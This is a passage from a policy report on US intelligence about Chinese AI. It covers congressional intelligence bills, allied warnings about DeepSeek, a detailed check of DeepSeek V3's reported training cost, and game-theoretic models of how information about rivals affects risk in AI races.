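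| Report how much money and staff go to open-source intelligence | House bill for 2027 | Proposed |

Of the four legal requirements, the technology strategy is the most useful for tracking Chinese AI. It must cover how agencies collect and analyse intelligence on critical technologies, and how they share it with departments that handle matters such as research and export controls. An intelligence report that a Singaporean company is a front for Chinese buyers is of little use if the officials who license chip exports never see it. The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, had 60 days to write the strategy.

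The China manager will cover "all intelligence collection matters" relating to the country, and so will have to divide their attention among AI, missiles, Taiwan and much else. The post expires at the end of 2030, and the Director may give it to someone who already works in the Director's office. In August 2025 the Director announced a plan to cut that office's staff by more than 40%.

The public part of the act covers Chinese biotechnology more extensively than Chinese AI. The U.S. Congress required a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most formal type of joint assessment, of China's advances in biotechnology. It also required a senior official for biotechnology at each of six agencies and a count of the staff who work on biotechnology threats. The act's section on AI covers protecting American AI from theft, the agencies' own use of AI and the DeepSeek ban, but has no equivalent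 requirements. The biotechnology estimate may also cover any field that the Director considers related, and the classified annex could contain orders on AI. The act also repealed an older section on trends in strategically important technologies, so Congress did not ask for more reporting on every technology.

A legal requirement is also weak evidence that an agency has done the work. In the statement accompanying the 2026 act, the Senate and House intelligence committees complained that a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine, which the previous year's act had required, did not exist. The agencies had not responded to repeated questions from Congress about it.

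### The bills for 2027

The Senate committee approved its bill for 2027 by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. It would extend the DeepSeek ban to any product or service from Chinese companies on three American blacklists. One is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which includes Z.ai. The existing ban has exceptions for research and national security, which analysts need because they have to run a model to study it.

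The bill would also set up a three-year pilot scheme in which the NSA's AI Security Center would share intelligence with American frontier developers. In its report, the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that it had repeatedly heard of a gap in engagement with these companies on foreign spying. It wanted faster security clearances for some of their staff, or one-time permission to see particular secrets. In return, the companies could voluntarily report attempts to copy their models' abilities. The arrangement could improve the evidence on distillation, because companies can see the requests but often not who is behind them, which the NSA may know without having seen the requests.

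But sharing makes it harder to get independent confirmation later. If the NSA tells a company which accounts to suspect, and the company then confirms that they look suspicious, the two findings may appear independent when they aren't. The September 2026 advisory on distillation already raises this problem.

The most ambitious provision would require the Director to give the president and the intelligence committees an analysis of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology, including advanced chips and model weights. The analysis would cover the buyer's dealings with China and whether the technology might be passed on. The committee knew of no formal mechanism that ensured such an assessment before an important export, although Congress had required comparable assessments in other fields.

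This would force agencies to answer a practical question about particular buyers, but the volume of work could be a problem. The committee describes the requirement as applying to every licence for the listed technologies, and the November 2026 export rule requires licences for more transactions. That rule also gives companies 90 days to license some existing arrangements, which would leave no time for a report due 90 days before the licence. Unless Congress limited the requirement to large or risky exports, analysts might produce routine paperwork instead of studying the most suspicious cases.

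The House committee approved its own bill on 20 July 2026. It would create a chief AI officer for all the agencies, expand the role of the NSA's AI Security Center and pay for wider use of frontier models in intelligence work. A previous Director had already appointed a chief AI officer, but it was unclear whether anyone still held the job, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The measures don't require anyone to study Chinese AI, though they would help agencies use AI in their other work on China, such as translating documents.

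On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill for 2027. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026) includes the intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. The committees' summer versions therefore indicate what legislators wanted, but may differ from what becomes law.

### What the agencies have published

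The US intelligence agencies' public threat assessment of March 2025 concluded that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. On the agencies' scale, that phrase means a probability of at least 95%. The conclusion is plausible, but a reader could have reached much the same one from China's public AI plan of 2017, which aimed to make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The agencies' conclusion is about China's ambition and doesn't estimate how many months Chinese models were behind.

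In the same assessment, the agencies judged that the Chinese military "probably" planned to use language models for deception, fake news, imitation of real people and attacks on networks. This judgement about intentions is more specific and could rest on secret reporting, but Chinese military researchers have also published papers on such uses. Readers can't tell which evidence the agencies relied on.

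Unnamed officials sometimes give more detail than published assessments. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence operations, had used shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round export controls, and had large numbers of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a weaker chip. If correct, the official's statement would answer several questions that public sources leave open. But the official offered no evidence, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in giving that answer.

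Public findings from allied governments mostly concern the risks of using Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's app:

- In February 2025 South Korea's National Intelligence Service accused the app of collecting too much personal data, including patterns in how people type. It also found that DeepSeek's answer about the origin of kimchi depended on the language of the question.
- The same month, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government systems because of an "unacceptable" security risk.
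- In July 2025 the Czech cyber security agency warned against DeepSeek's products, and the government banned them from public administration.
- In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau published its inspection of five Chinese apps.

Agencies can publish findings of this kind without exposing a secret source, because anyone can inspect an app. Publishing an estimate of an unreleased model's ability might reveal to Beijing that an agency had a source inside the company. Published assessments therefore overrepresent what agencies can learn from public material, and agencies may have secret estimates that they haven't published. The Five Eyes warning of April 2026 made a prediction, but not about Chinese models in particular.

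### Should there be an open-source agency?

The U.S. House bill for 2026 defined open-source intelligence broadly enough to include information sold commercially. A satellite picture that analysts buy counts as open source, as does a conversation at an open conference. A picture from a spy satellite does not, even if it shows the same view.

Many specialists believe that secret agencies neglect open-source material. Hannas and Chang have proposed a national centre in response. Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who studies intelligence, has argued for a dedicated open-source agency, because organisations built to obtain secrets will always put secrets first. Their staff gain status by producing what nobody else has. An analyst who solves a problem with a patent or a company report may have better evidence, but the result looks less impressive in a briefing.

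Security rules add to the problem. Many analysts work in rooms where they can't bring a phone or freely use the internet, which makes it harder to follow Chinese social media or download a new model on the day of its release. Checks on applicants' foreign contacts can also delay or exclude people with family in China, who often know the language best. An agency that dealt only with public information could hire them more easily and publish its findings, as CSET does.

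Defenders of secret collection reply that public sources can't reveal what a company or the Chinese state deliberately hides. Analysts at a separate agency might not know which public facts matter. Without access to a secret report about a planned data centre, for example, they may search through thousands of tenders and miss the relevant one. A new agency would also compete with existing ones for the few people who know both Chinese and machine learning.

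Congress has tried to improve coordination without creating an agency. Its 2004 intelligence reform urged the Director to set up an open-source centre, and the CIA opened one the next year. In 2024 the agencies adopted a strategy that called open-source intelligence the source "of first resort". The House bill for 2026, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), would have required the Director to name officials responsible for six areas, including training, tools, data purchases and cooperation with outsiders, though one official could have held all six posts. It would also have required the agencies to tell one another about their open-source projects and avoid buying the same data twice.

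The bill's sponsors seem to have expected resistance. They proposed to withhold 2% of the Director's management account, about $13.5 million, until the Director delivered open-source plans and updates that an earlier act had required. They also wanted a study of how intelligence agencies could support other departments' open-source work, which would have mattered to the Commerce Department's export officials. The final law included none of these open-source reforms. The House committee tried again in 2026 with provisions on sharing and on using AI to process public material. It also wants to know how many staff each programme assigns to open-source work, which suggests that legislators still don't have a reliable count.

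Better open-source intelligence is easier to justify than a separate agency. Much of what Washington wants to know about Chinese models becomes public within months. DeepSeek published the design of V3 and an estimate of its training cost weeks before investors panicked in January 2025, so officials could have learned both by reading the report, without more spies. A new agency could have missed the report's importance just as easily if nobody there understood how to train a model.

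Technical staff are hard to find for either kind of work. The standard federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers, although agencies can make some exceptions. The Senate's bill would let intelligence staff work temporarily at technology companies to gain experience. It would also repeal the legal basis for the agencies' joint foreign-language programme and for their innovation unit. Each agency could still teach Chinese on its own, but analysts who can read it are already scarce.

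### How China protects its AI companies

China has made it harder for foreigners to meet its AI researchers. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports.

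Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets, and that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage over Beijing. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. Officials may also have wanted to make it harder for foreign companies to hire the researchers. The travel restrictions are therefore good evidence that Beijing considers these people valuable, but not that DeepSeek was hiding a much stronger model.

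Travel limits make human intelligence harder because an American officer can meet a source more safely in Singapore or Paris than in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters. They also stop ordinary conversations between researchers, which have taught foreigners a lot about Chinese AI without spying. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, increases the risk for people who stay in China. It covers documents and data related to national security as well as formal state secrets, so an engineer may not know which technical details are safe to discuss with a foreigner.

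The United States is reducing contact too. The House bill for 2027 would deny intelligence funding to the Department of Energy's national laboratories unless they refused entry to people from countries such as China. The House Intelligence Committee wants to prevent spying, which is a reasonable aim at laboratories that design nuclear weapons. But the AI Action Plan relies on the department to help gather intelligence on foreign AI projects, and the department's scientists would have fewer chances to talk to the people who know most about those projects.

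## DeepSeek's training cost: one figure checked against other sources

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in late December 2024, put the training cost at $5.576 million. A month later the figure helped set off a stock market panic. Analysts, a congressional committee, a scientific journal and three American security agencies have since published evidence or claims relevant to the figure, which makes it a good test of how different kinds of evidence fit together.

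### What DeepSeek counted

DeepSeek estimated its training cost by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with slower connections between chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
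| Later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments, which would include any failed runs. A rental price also leaves out salaries and doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for chips it owned. The Next Platform gave the same breakdown in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, but said it had no idea whether $2 was the going rate in China.

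Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* pointed out that compute figures are part of how a laboratory presents itself. DeepSeek presented itself as a small team that could achieve a lot with few resources.

### January 2025

On 26 December the programmer and blogger Willison wrote that the training cost was by far the most interesting detail of V3, but the stock market did not react. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on the benchmarks DeepSeek published, and DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1.

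A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in history, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Investors feared that if a leading model cost only $6 million to train, technology companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

This fear combined the cost of V3 with the abilities of R1, whose own training cost DeepSeek had not yet published. It also compared the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies. In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) likened this to treating the cost of one part as the cost of the entire product. A fairer comparison is with the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they put at tens of millions of dollars. V3 still cost less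 than that, but not a hundred times less.

Epoch AI thought that most of the price difference between R1 and OpenAI's model came from OpenAI's large profit margins and DeepSeek's very small ones, so R1's low price did not necessarily mean that it had been cheap to make. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, but few people outside the industry had noticed.

Some commentators concluded from the figure that a Chinese company could manage with few chips, and that export controls had therefore failed. Others thought the figure was false or misleading. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million "exaggerated and a little bit misleading", according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Tsai (2025). He complained that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of the final round of training. The figure did cover only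 that round, as DeepSeek itself had stated.

The case against export controls was weaker than it looked. Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100, until October 2023. If DeepSeek bought its H800s before then, V3 is evidence of a gap in the first version of the controls, and the later rules had not yet had much time to work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argued more modestly that hardware controls can't completely stop a country from building models close to the frontier. It also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

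### Does the stated compute fit the model?

Outsiders can check whether 2.664 million chip-hours would be enough to pre-train a model of V3's size. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six:

training operations ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 trillion trillion

The chips ran for a combined 2.664 million hours, or about 9.6 billion seconds. Dividing the operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip.

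Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the H800 that can do about 1,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so the chips would have run at 23% of their theoretical speed. The Next Platform presumed that DeepSeek had the faster version, which matches the H100's 1,979 trillion, so the chips would have run at 17%. Both percentages are believable, and if anything a little low. Epoch AI wrote that the real puzzle was why the training had cost so much. It attributed the cost to V3's experts being spread over many chips, which had to keep sending each other data. By its pessimistic estimate, one part of this traffic could have taken 11 of the 55 days of pre-training.

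Outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for how many tokens it used. If it had trained on twice as many as it reported, pre-training would have cost about $11 million at the same chip rental price and efficiency. For the true cost to be ten times the reported figure, DeepSeek would have had to train on nearly 150 trillion tokens or run its chips at about 2% of their theoretical speed.

Meta's figures provide another check. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used for V3. Llama was trained on about the same amount of text as V3 but uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two companies therefore got almost the same amount of calculation out of each chip-hour. DeepSeek needed fewer chip-hours because V3 requires less calculation, so its claim doesn't depend on unusually efficient use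 of its chips.

It is harder to explain how V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with so little compute. Epoch AI credits improvements in the model's design, most of which DeepSeek had published. It suspects that better data may also have helped, but outsiders know much less about the data.

### DeepSeek's chips

Sources differ most in their estimates of DeepSeek's hardware. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, which include the H100, H800 and H20. It shared them with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100s. The table shows the SemiAnalysis breakdown that the House Select Committee on the CCP used in its April 2025 report.

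| Chip | Estimated number | Legal position in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | High-Flyer bought them in 2021, before the controls |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Still legal in January 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Banned since 2022 |

The committee's total of 60,000 chips therefore doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis's estimate, although it appears in an official document. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted from export". Based on this table, up to 20,000 of those chips could have been legal when DeepSeek or High-Flyer bought them. The H100s are the chips that would suggest smuggling, unless the companies were using them outside China. The committee noted that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the charges don't show how many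 chips arrived.

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They published few details of how they reached these figures, and SemiAnalysis sells its more detailed data on chips. But Patel had already written in November 2024, before DeepSeek published V3's cost, that the company had over 50,000 Hopper chips, so he didn't invent the chip count to explain away that cost.

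A fleet worth $1.6 billion is compatible with a training run that cost $5.6 million. The 2,048 chips used for V3 would be about a fifth of DeepSeek's estimated H800s. If all 50,000 Hopper chips ran at once, they would supply V3's chip-hours in under two and a half days. DeepSeek could have used many times as much compute on experiments as on the official run, and its report would still be accurate.

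Patel and colleagues mention one such cost, that of developing multi-head latent attention, a technique that greatly reduces the memory a model needs during long conversations. The work took DeepSeek several months. Staff costs probably also exceeded the cost of the official training run. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees, which would put the payroll at $15 million a year, assuming an average of $100,000 each.

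Nvidia's records probably don't provide independent support for DeepSeek's figure. In a January 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quoted an internal Nvidia report that V3 had needed only 2.788 million H800-hours. The quoted sentence is almost identical to one in the summary of DeepSeek's own report, so Nvidia's staff had probably copied it. The letter is better evidence that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek to train more efficiently. DeepSeek's accounts of its costs don't include the value of that help.

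### The separate cost of R1

DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, eight months after the panic. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, gives the cost only in a supplement. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version that DeepSeek posted online, reports that turning V3's pre-trained version into R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Most of that was spent on R1-Zero, an intermediate model that learned to reason mainly through trial and error. R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours on 512 chips.

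Before this disclosure, Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek had left out R1's compute because the number would show that DeepSeek had more chips than it had implied. Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million, using details in the first version of the paper. It had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step, and warned that its estimate was about as likely to be too high as too low. If DeepSeek's later figure is right, that estimate was more than three times the actual cost, and Patel and colleagues were wrong about why DeepSeek had left out the number.

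But the $294,000 figure, like the $5.6 million one, leaves out earlier experiments. In this case, DeepSeek had first tried its methods on a smaller model using A100 chips. The journal's referees also had no practical way to audit the chip-hours.

The new figure was also misunderstood. A report carried by CTV News began by saying DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, much less than the figures reported for American rivals. But R1 was built on V3, so the comparable cost is the sum of the two models' figures, about $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained this in the text, but its subheading said DeepSeek made the model for $300,000.

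### What distilled data might add

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the "true cost" of data obtained by distillation. They gave no amount, and most of the American models they listed came out after V3 and R1.

The House committee had published more specific allegations in April 2025. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models and used them to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI also saw similarities between R1 and its own models in reasoning and phrasing.

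DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the longer paper, they wrote that V3's pre-training data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, though some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. These statements conflict with OpenAI's account if that account means DeepSeek trained R1 on the reasoning it allegedly extracted. They don't rule out DeepSeek using OpenAI's models to grade answers or filter data.

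Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs. But he thought DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them, based on other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work. DeepSeek could still have used the outputs to save time.

The size of R1's fine-tuning data suggests roughly what distillation could have cost. DeepSeek used about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. If it had bought them all from OpenAI at o1's price of $60 per million, it would have paid about $260,000, less than 5% of the combined cost of V3 and R1. If it had kept only one answer in ten, it would have paid $2.6 million. These are hypothetical costs, not estimates of what DeepSeek spent, because DeepSeek says it generated the reasoning examples with its own models, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers.

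V3 and R1 would look cheap even at the higher amount. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies spent developing the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied. In that case, DeepSeek's figure could be accurate but still a poor guide to what a company would have to spend without a stronger model to learn from.

### Why Washington was surprised

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, its staff briefed senior US officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, and told them OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek "burst onto the scene" five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025), reporting on a talk by OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan. She called DeepSeek's emergence a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the US government.

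OpenAI correctly estimated when a rival would catch up, but it had expected an American company to do so first, not a Chinese one. Officials who took the briefing seriously should have expected a rival around the turn of the year, but they had less reason to think it would come from Hangzhou.

Better secret intelligence would have made little difference to this surprise. DeepSeek had described multi-head latent attention in May 2024 and had published the reinforcement learning method behind R1 earlier that year. In November it previewed R1, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. By late December anyone could download V3. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek had developed most of R1's ingredients gradually in 2024, and that building a strong, cheap base model was most of the difficulty. Secret sources could have helped more with questions that are still open, such as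 how many H100s DeepSeek had.

Some outsiders understood the papers. Patel and colleagues wrote that they had been discussing DeepSeek for months and that multi-head latent attention had interested many leading American laboratories. The analysis was therefore possible with public material, and the main failure before January seems to have been inattention. The evidence for this is thin, because Mulligan described how officials reacted, not what was in their files, and her job was to build closer ties between OpenAI and the security agencies. An intelligence analyst may have written a good warning that never reached the people she met.

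The panic arose because many investors and commentators ignored the stated exclusions and treated the figure as the cost of building a frontier model.

In its April report, the House committee recommended that agencies identify the companies, researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks most important to China's progress in advanced AI. Such a list would have helped with DeepSeek only if someone had added the company, then a little-known subsidiary of a hedge fund, before January 2025.

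### How the claims hold up

| Claim | Judgement |
|---|---|
| V3's official training took about 2.8 million chip-hours | Very probably true, since it fits the model's size and Meta's figures |
| DeepSeek developed V3 for under $6 million | False, because this leaves out research, experiments and staff |
| DeepSeek lied about the cost of the training run | No good evidence |
| V3 proved that chip controls don't work | It doesn't follow, since Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023 |
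| DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips | Plausible, but the published totals all come from one research firm |
| R1 depended on OpenAI's outputs | Unproven, and the two companies' accounts conflict |

It is also unclear whether DeepSeek was more efficient than the best American developers. Patel and colleagues thought it had found improvements that leading laboratories had not yet achieved, while Epoch AI guessed that it was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published the chip-hours used to train its leading models, so outsiders knew less about their training costs than about DeepSeek's.

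## What knowledge of a rival's progress does to a race: models and policy

Officials who had followed DeepSeek's papers would have been less surprised in January 2025, but they might not have made safer decisions. In formal models of technology races, competitors who learn more about their rivals sometimes take greater risks.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that race to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

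- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ.
- µ is the highest possible capability. The larger it is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

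Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. With two teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know (the maximum is always 1):

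| What teams know | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | µ / 2*e* |
| Their own capability (private information) | *c* / (1 + *e*) |
| Both capabilities (public information) | Δ / *e*, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability |

With public information, the leader cuts safety just enough that the follower wouldn't gain by cutting its own further.

Suppose *e* is 1, µ is 2, the leader's capability is 1.5 and the follower's is 1.1. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety to 0.4 because its advantage is only 0.4, and the risk rises to 60%. If the follower's capability is instead 0.3, public information lets the leader take full precautions, and the risk falls to zero.

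Information therefore helps when the teams are far apart in capability and hurts when they are close. The next table shows the risk averaged over all capabilities two teams might have.

| Enmity (*e*) | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

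Public information is safer than private information only in the last row. In that row, the leader takes full precautions once its lead reaches 0.5, while a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above 0.67.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

In the model, the race is safest when teams know nothing, even about their own progress. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case resembled AI research in 2013, when nobody knew which approach would work. It has little practical relevance today because developers constantly test their own models. Intelligence about a rival moves a race from private towards public information, which can raise or lower the risk, as the table shows.

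The model assumes that the teams' information is correct, but its formulas also suggest what would happen if it were wrong. Suppose the leader is again at 1.5 and believes the follower is at 1.1 when it is really at 0.3. The leader then needlessly accepts a 60% risk of disaster. If the leader instead believes the follower is at 0.3 when it is really at 1.1, the leader takes full precautions, and the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.6. The risk is then about 40%, lower than if the leader had known the truth, but the leader loses the race. A government that cares mostly about winning will therefore worry more about overlooking a close rival than about imagining one.

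### Assumptions that change the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete, and each has a performance *k*, which is its capability minus its safety level. The probability that state 1 wins is:

e^(m*k*₁) / (e^(m*k*₁) + e^(m*k*₂))

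Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. If state 1 is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when it is lower. When m is low, luck matters a lot, so two states that know they are close gain little by cutting safety. With private information, weak states keep taking risks because they suspect they are behind.

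Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Once the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent heavily and pressed ahead despite a physicist's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere.

Governments' behaviour depends on how decisive they think the race is. One paper warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could itself increase the risk, and gave language models as an example. It cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, a view that looks much weaker after three years of rapid progress.

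Their model also covers races in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If one state minds a disaster less than the other, both become less careful.

In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a larger gap reduces risk when states have low enmity but increases it when they are bitter enemies. Telling a hostile government that it is far behind may therefore not reduce the risk.

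### The missile gap

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how poor information can affect a race. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal of intercontinental missiles, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, so the United States built its own quickly. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while the United States had 40. The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

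The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) compared this mistake with claims about an AI race, and RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) listed an "artificial intelligence gap" among its modern successors. The comparison is a useful warning, but anyone with enough chips can test DeepSeek's V4-Pro, while nobody outside the Soviet Union could test its missiles.

The history is also weak evidence for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the missile race as dangerous because information was private, and the space race as dangerous because information was public and the rivals were close. Both races were between the same two countries, and the Soviet boast about missiles came in the same month as the launch of Sputnik. With so few cases, it is easy to fit each one to a category afterwards.

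### When rivals can respond to each other

The teams in these models choose a safety level once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two companies can at any time change how fast they develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, where 1 is the fastest a company can develop AI. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of safety research.

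Information about a rival's progress matters when the danger is moderate, where each company holds back because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. If the danger is low, the companies race regardless of what they know about each other. If it is high enough, they can both keep to a safe pace even when they hide their progress.

A company that can hide its new models for a time *L* can cheat and build a lead of (1 − *g*) × *L*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the delay is six months and *g* is one half, the lead is worth three months of full-speed development. Longer delays make cheating more tempting, and beyond a certain point restraint breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track models inside companies before release. This would make restraint possible but wouldn't guarantee it, because in their model it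 is also an equilibrium for both companies to race, whatever the delay.

Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), found a drawback to transparency. In its model, a company that stops can't start again, and neither company knows whether its rival would ever stop. When trust is moderate, quicker news of a rival's decision can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. Even quicker news solves this problem, so a small improvement in transparency can be worse than none.

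Both papers model companies, though their authors think the results may apply to the United States and China. An agreement between governments would need fast, reliable information about unreleased models, which public rankings don't provide.

### The case for measuring AI

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that governments should measure AI continuously instead of gathering experts whenever something happens. Anthropic was one of the companies that such a system would cover. Among other things, they wanted governments to test AI systems, compare countries and track who was using large amounts of compute. Tracking compute use could give early warning of a powerful model.

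They predicted that governments without such a system would be caught off guard and respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also expected private organisations to fill the gap with measurements serving narrow commercial interests. The second prediction is partly right, since companies publish several of the best-known rankings, but research groups and government testers now publish a lot too. The reaction to Kimi K3 fits the first prediction better. Within days, the president threatened to block Chinese models, while experts were still arguing about how good K3 was.

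Whittlestone and Clark thought governments needed no more access to commercial systems than an ordinary customer has. That limit now looks too strict, because companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for developers to report their models' capabilities, their hardware stocks and any incidents, and for legal protection for employees who raise concerns. It also recommends that governments track progress abroad. But American law can't make DeepSeek or Moonshot AI report to Washington, so foreign tracking will remain less complete than domestic monitoring.

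The case for measurement and the precipice model can both be right, because a team in the model can use information only to change its own safety level, whereas a government can also repair vulnerable software, regulate its own developers or negotiate with a rival. Armstrong and colleagues accept that teams could avoid the dangerous equilibrium by coordinating, and that secrecy might make trust harder to build. Measurement is most likely to reduce risk when officials have such options and are willing to use them. Whittlestone and Clark don't discuss whether comparing countries might make governments race harder.

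### Who gains from an estimate

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) argues that neither governments nor companies have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition seldom becomes visible until an event such as the release of DeepSeek's R1. This is a little too strong, because companies readily disclose progress that attracts customers. They have much less reason to disclose failures, shortages or unreleased models, so their disclosures are selective.

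Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere, but points out that others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments. People can also benefit from making China look weak.

| Who | What they gain if China looks close | What they gain if China looks far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers | Customers and investors | Less risk of American sanctions |
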